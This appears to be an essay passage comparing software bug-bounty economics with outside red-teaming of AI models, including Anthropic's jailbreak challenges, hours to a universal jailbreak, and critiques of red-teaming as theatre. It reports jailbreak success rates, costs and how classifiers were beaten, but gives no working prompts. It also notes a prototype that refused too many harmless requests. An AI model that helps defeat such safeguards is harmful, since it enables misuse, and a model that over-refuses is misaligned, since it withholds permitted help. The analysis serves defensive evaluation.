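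Network Computing reports that Chrome's rewards cost an average of $485 a day and Firefox's $658, while one developer on a browser's security team would cost about $500 a day. Each company therefore got about a quarter of its patched flaws for roughly the price of one more employee. The comparison leaves out the time that staff spend checking reports. Much of the saving comes from hunters who earn little, as most people who received a reward received only one.

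These are good prices for bugs, but they don't measure how much safer the browsers became. Employees might have found some of the same flaws a little later, and some hunters would have reported theirs for free. Browser makers also pay as much for a flaw that no attacker would have found as for one that a criminal was about to use.

Finifter and colleagues also found that Firefox had far more critical flaws than Chrome, which they attributed to a difference in architecture. Chrome's designers had divided the browser into parts with limited permissions, which reduced the damage a flaw in one part could do, including flaws nobody had found yet. Outsiders may therefore do more good by persuading a maker to redesign its product than by reporting another 500 bugs.

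The clearest example of such a change is OpenSSL. In April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read parts of a server's memory. According to Herr and colleagues, it had gone unnoticed for years before a Google employee and a Finnish security firm found it within days of each other. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) reports that by the end of 2016, monthly changes to the code had tripled, the project had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities, and the code had become much less complex. Heartbleed also prompted technology companies that had relied on OpenSSL for years to start funding it, so the finders share the credit for these improvements with the funders.

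A maker doesn't always learn so much from outside reports. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox. Both programs had fewer known flaws for their size as they aged, because finders kept working through the old code. But new code showed no lasting improvement in either program. If years of reports had taught the developers to make fewer mistakes, flaws in new code should have become rarer. The best case for learning may be the one made by Ariel Waissbein of Core Security, whom Rescorla (2004) quotes in another message from June 2004. Waissbein thought the benefit came when the field learned from its mistakes, built a theory around them and found conclusive solutions. Programmers have such a solution for SQL injection but not for jailbreaks.

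OpenSSL also shows why buyers can't judge a product by counting its known flaws. The project reported many more vulnerabilities after it improved than before, because people had started looking for them. A customer who switched to a rival with fewer reports might have chosen a program that nobody had examined.

### Anthropic's public challenge

For AI models, the closest equivalent to these studies is a series of tests that Anthropic ran on its classifiers, for which the figures are the company's own. In 2024 it invited hackers to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a single method of getting the model to answer ten forbidden questions. It estimated that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused so many harmless requests that it would have been impractical in a product, so Anthropic built a less restrictive version.

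In automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the unprotected model and 4.4% of the time against the model with the new classifiers. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by about 24%.

The public challenge in February 2025 targeted this version. In about a week, 339 people had more than 300,000 conversations with it and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total, or about $15 for each of those 3,700 hours.

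The challenge showed that the classifiers could be broken, but it is weaker evidence that the less restrictive version was easier to break than the prototype. Contestants found one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. If the prototype had been equally easy to break, testers would still have had a 44% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours.

In January 2026, Anthropic described a newer system that reads the question and answer together, because testers had found attacks that looked harmless to a classifier reading only one of them. This kind of change can block a whole class of attacks. In about 1,700 hours of testing, red-teamers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. At the rate seen in the earlier public challenge, there was a 63% chance of finding no universal jailbreak in that time, so the result is weak evidence that the new system is harder to break. The practical improvement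 is clearer. The new classifiers need only about 1% more computing and refuse about 0.05% of ordinary requests, which makes it easier for the company to leave them switched on.

These calculations wrongly treat every hour of attack as equal, but they are still a useful warning against reading much into one or two jailbreaks. The prices Anthropic offers may also be informative. Its maximum payment for a universal jailbreak rose from $15,000 in 2024 to $25,000 in 2025 and $35,000 in 2026. Jailbreaks may have become harder to find, or the company may value them more as its models have become more dangerous.

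### Hours to a universal jailbreak

The a × d/N model leaves out what attackers do after losing a flaw. A group that loses a browser exploit may need months to replace it, whereas someone who loses a jailbreak can start work on another the same evening. Measuring how long attackers take to replace a lost flaw is therefore more useful for AI models.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one, roughly a 40-fold increase. The institute also found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

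Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the gap between them might reflect differences between developers as much as progress over time. Later results don't continue the pattern. In April 2026 the institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, though that test concerned cyberattacks.

Seven hours is a real obstacle for someone who is just curious, but a small one for a well-funded group with an expert on staff. A longer search also gives the company more chances to notice and close the account. The institute's testers do this work for a living, so an amateur would probably need much longer. Anthropic's contestants, most of whom were not professionals, needed a combined 3,700 hours to find one universal jailbreak in a different system. Any figure for how many hours a model takes to break should therefore include who did the work.

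Buyers and regulators can learn more from how much effort it takes to break a model than from a count of its known jailbreaks, which can rise just because more people have tested it. FAR.AI's leaderboard, for example, lists the dollar cost of breaking each model. There is little evidence yet that customers choose models on this basis. The US government acted on a single finding when it restricted Fable 5, and the model came back with a new classifier against one technique.

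### How much credit outsiders deserve

It is hard to say how much of the increase in effort is due to outsiders. Anthropic's employees designed the classifiers, and the fall from 86% to 4.4% came before the public challenge. The institute is an evaluator that was given access, not an independent hacker. Even the people who attacked the 2024 prototype had been invited.

Outsiders still contributed in ways these figures don't measure. Hobbyists and academics had been publishing jailbreaks since 2022, which gave companies a reason to build stronger safeguards and examples to test them against. The public challenge also exposed a universal jailbreak that Anthropic's own testing had not found. An employee might have found it eventually, but in the meantime the company could have mistaken the earlier result of no successes for proof that its safeguards were strong.

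A proper test would start with two copies of a model. Outsiders would attack one for six months and report what they found, while the company's staff worked on both. New testers, who didn't know which was which, would then measure how long each copy took to break. No company has published such a test. Without one, the evidence suggests that outsiders help when the company acts on their reports, but how much they help is unknown.

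Outside hackers who test a hosted model have an advantage that software researchers lacked, because the company can fix a flaw by changing a classifier, without sending anyone a patch to study. Rescorla's objection depended on the damage that attackers do after a fix reveals the flaw to them (C_pub), and he allowed that finding flaws might be worthwhile if makers could fix them without disclosing them. When a company fixes a hosted model this way, C_pub is close to zero, so his condition holds whenever there is any chance that an attacker would find the same jailbreak. The company still has to weigh the benefit against the testers' time and the harmless requests that the new classifier blocks. The advantage disappears if the hacker posts the prompt before the fix, or if people can download the model.

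### Security theatre

Bruce Schneier, who later co-wrote the study of repeat discoveries, popularised the term "security theatre" for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Critics have applied the term to AI red-teaming, including Feffer and colleagues in 2024, after finding that the early exercises had no common standard for what to test, who should test it or what to report afterwards. Without such a standard, a regulator learns almost nothing when a company truthfully announces that it red-teamed its model. Feffer and colleagues proposed a bank of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise, so they evidently thought that red-teaming could be done properly.

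Spelda and Stritecky are more pessimistic in *Security practices in AI development* (2025). They argue that no amount of training and red-teaming can guarantee that a model is safe, and compare the problem to testing software. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no choices has more than a billion possible paths, so testers can try only a sample. To infer anything about the rest, they have to assume something about where the errors are, which nobody knows. A model accepts even more varied input. They conclude that companies use testing to make their safety claims acceptable to the public, although it can't guarantee safety. They add that people can undo the safety training of some models with fewer than 100 examples, so testing offers even less assurance about a model that anyone can download.

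Spelda and Stritecky's argument counts against a promise that a model is safe, but the claim for outside hackers is only that they make a model harder to abuse. A model that takes seven hours to abuse is better protected than one that takes 10 minutes, though neither is guaranteed to be safe. Spelda and Stritecky themselves acknowledge some evidence that classifiers make jailbreaking harder.

Majumdar and colleagues offer a more practical test. They consider red-teaming performative unless the organisation tracks what testers find, decides what matters most, makes repairs and checks that the repairs haven't caused new problems. By this standard, Anthropic's challenge was not performative. The company disclosed that contestants had won, and its later system dealt with a kind of attack that testers had found. Outsiders can't judge whether a company meets the standard if it announces only how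 many hours its testers worked.

Pliny uses the same phrase for the safeguards, whereas Feffer and colleagues used it for the testing. In their interview with Latent Space, Pliny and John V doubted that the safeguards are useful, partly because open models are close behind the restricted ones. If they are right, better testing won't help, because it only strengthens useless safeguards.

Anthropic made a similar argument in its dispute with the US government, saying that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Both arguments depend on what an attacker can get elsewhere. A safeguard does little good if the attacker can download an equally capable model with no restrictions. If open models are six months behind, a safeguard that holds until they catch up delays the attacker by six months.

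The value of the delay depends on what defenders do with it. In six months, Anthropic's partners could use the less restricted Mythos 5 to find and patch a good deal of vulnerable software. Six months would be less useful against a biological weapon, because a new vaccine usually takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software patch.
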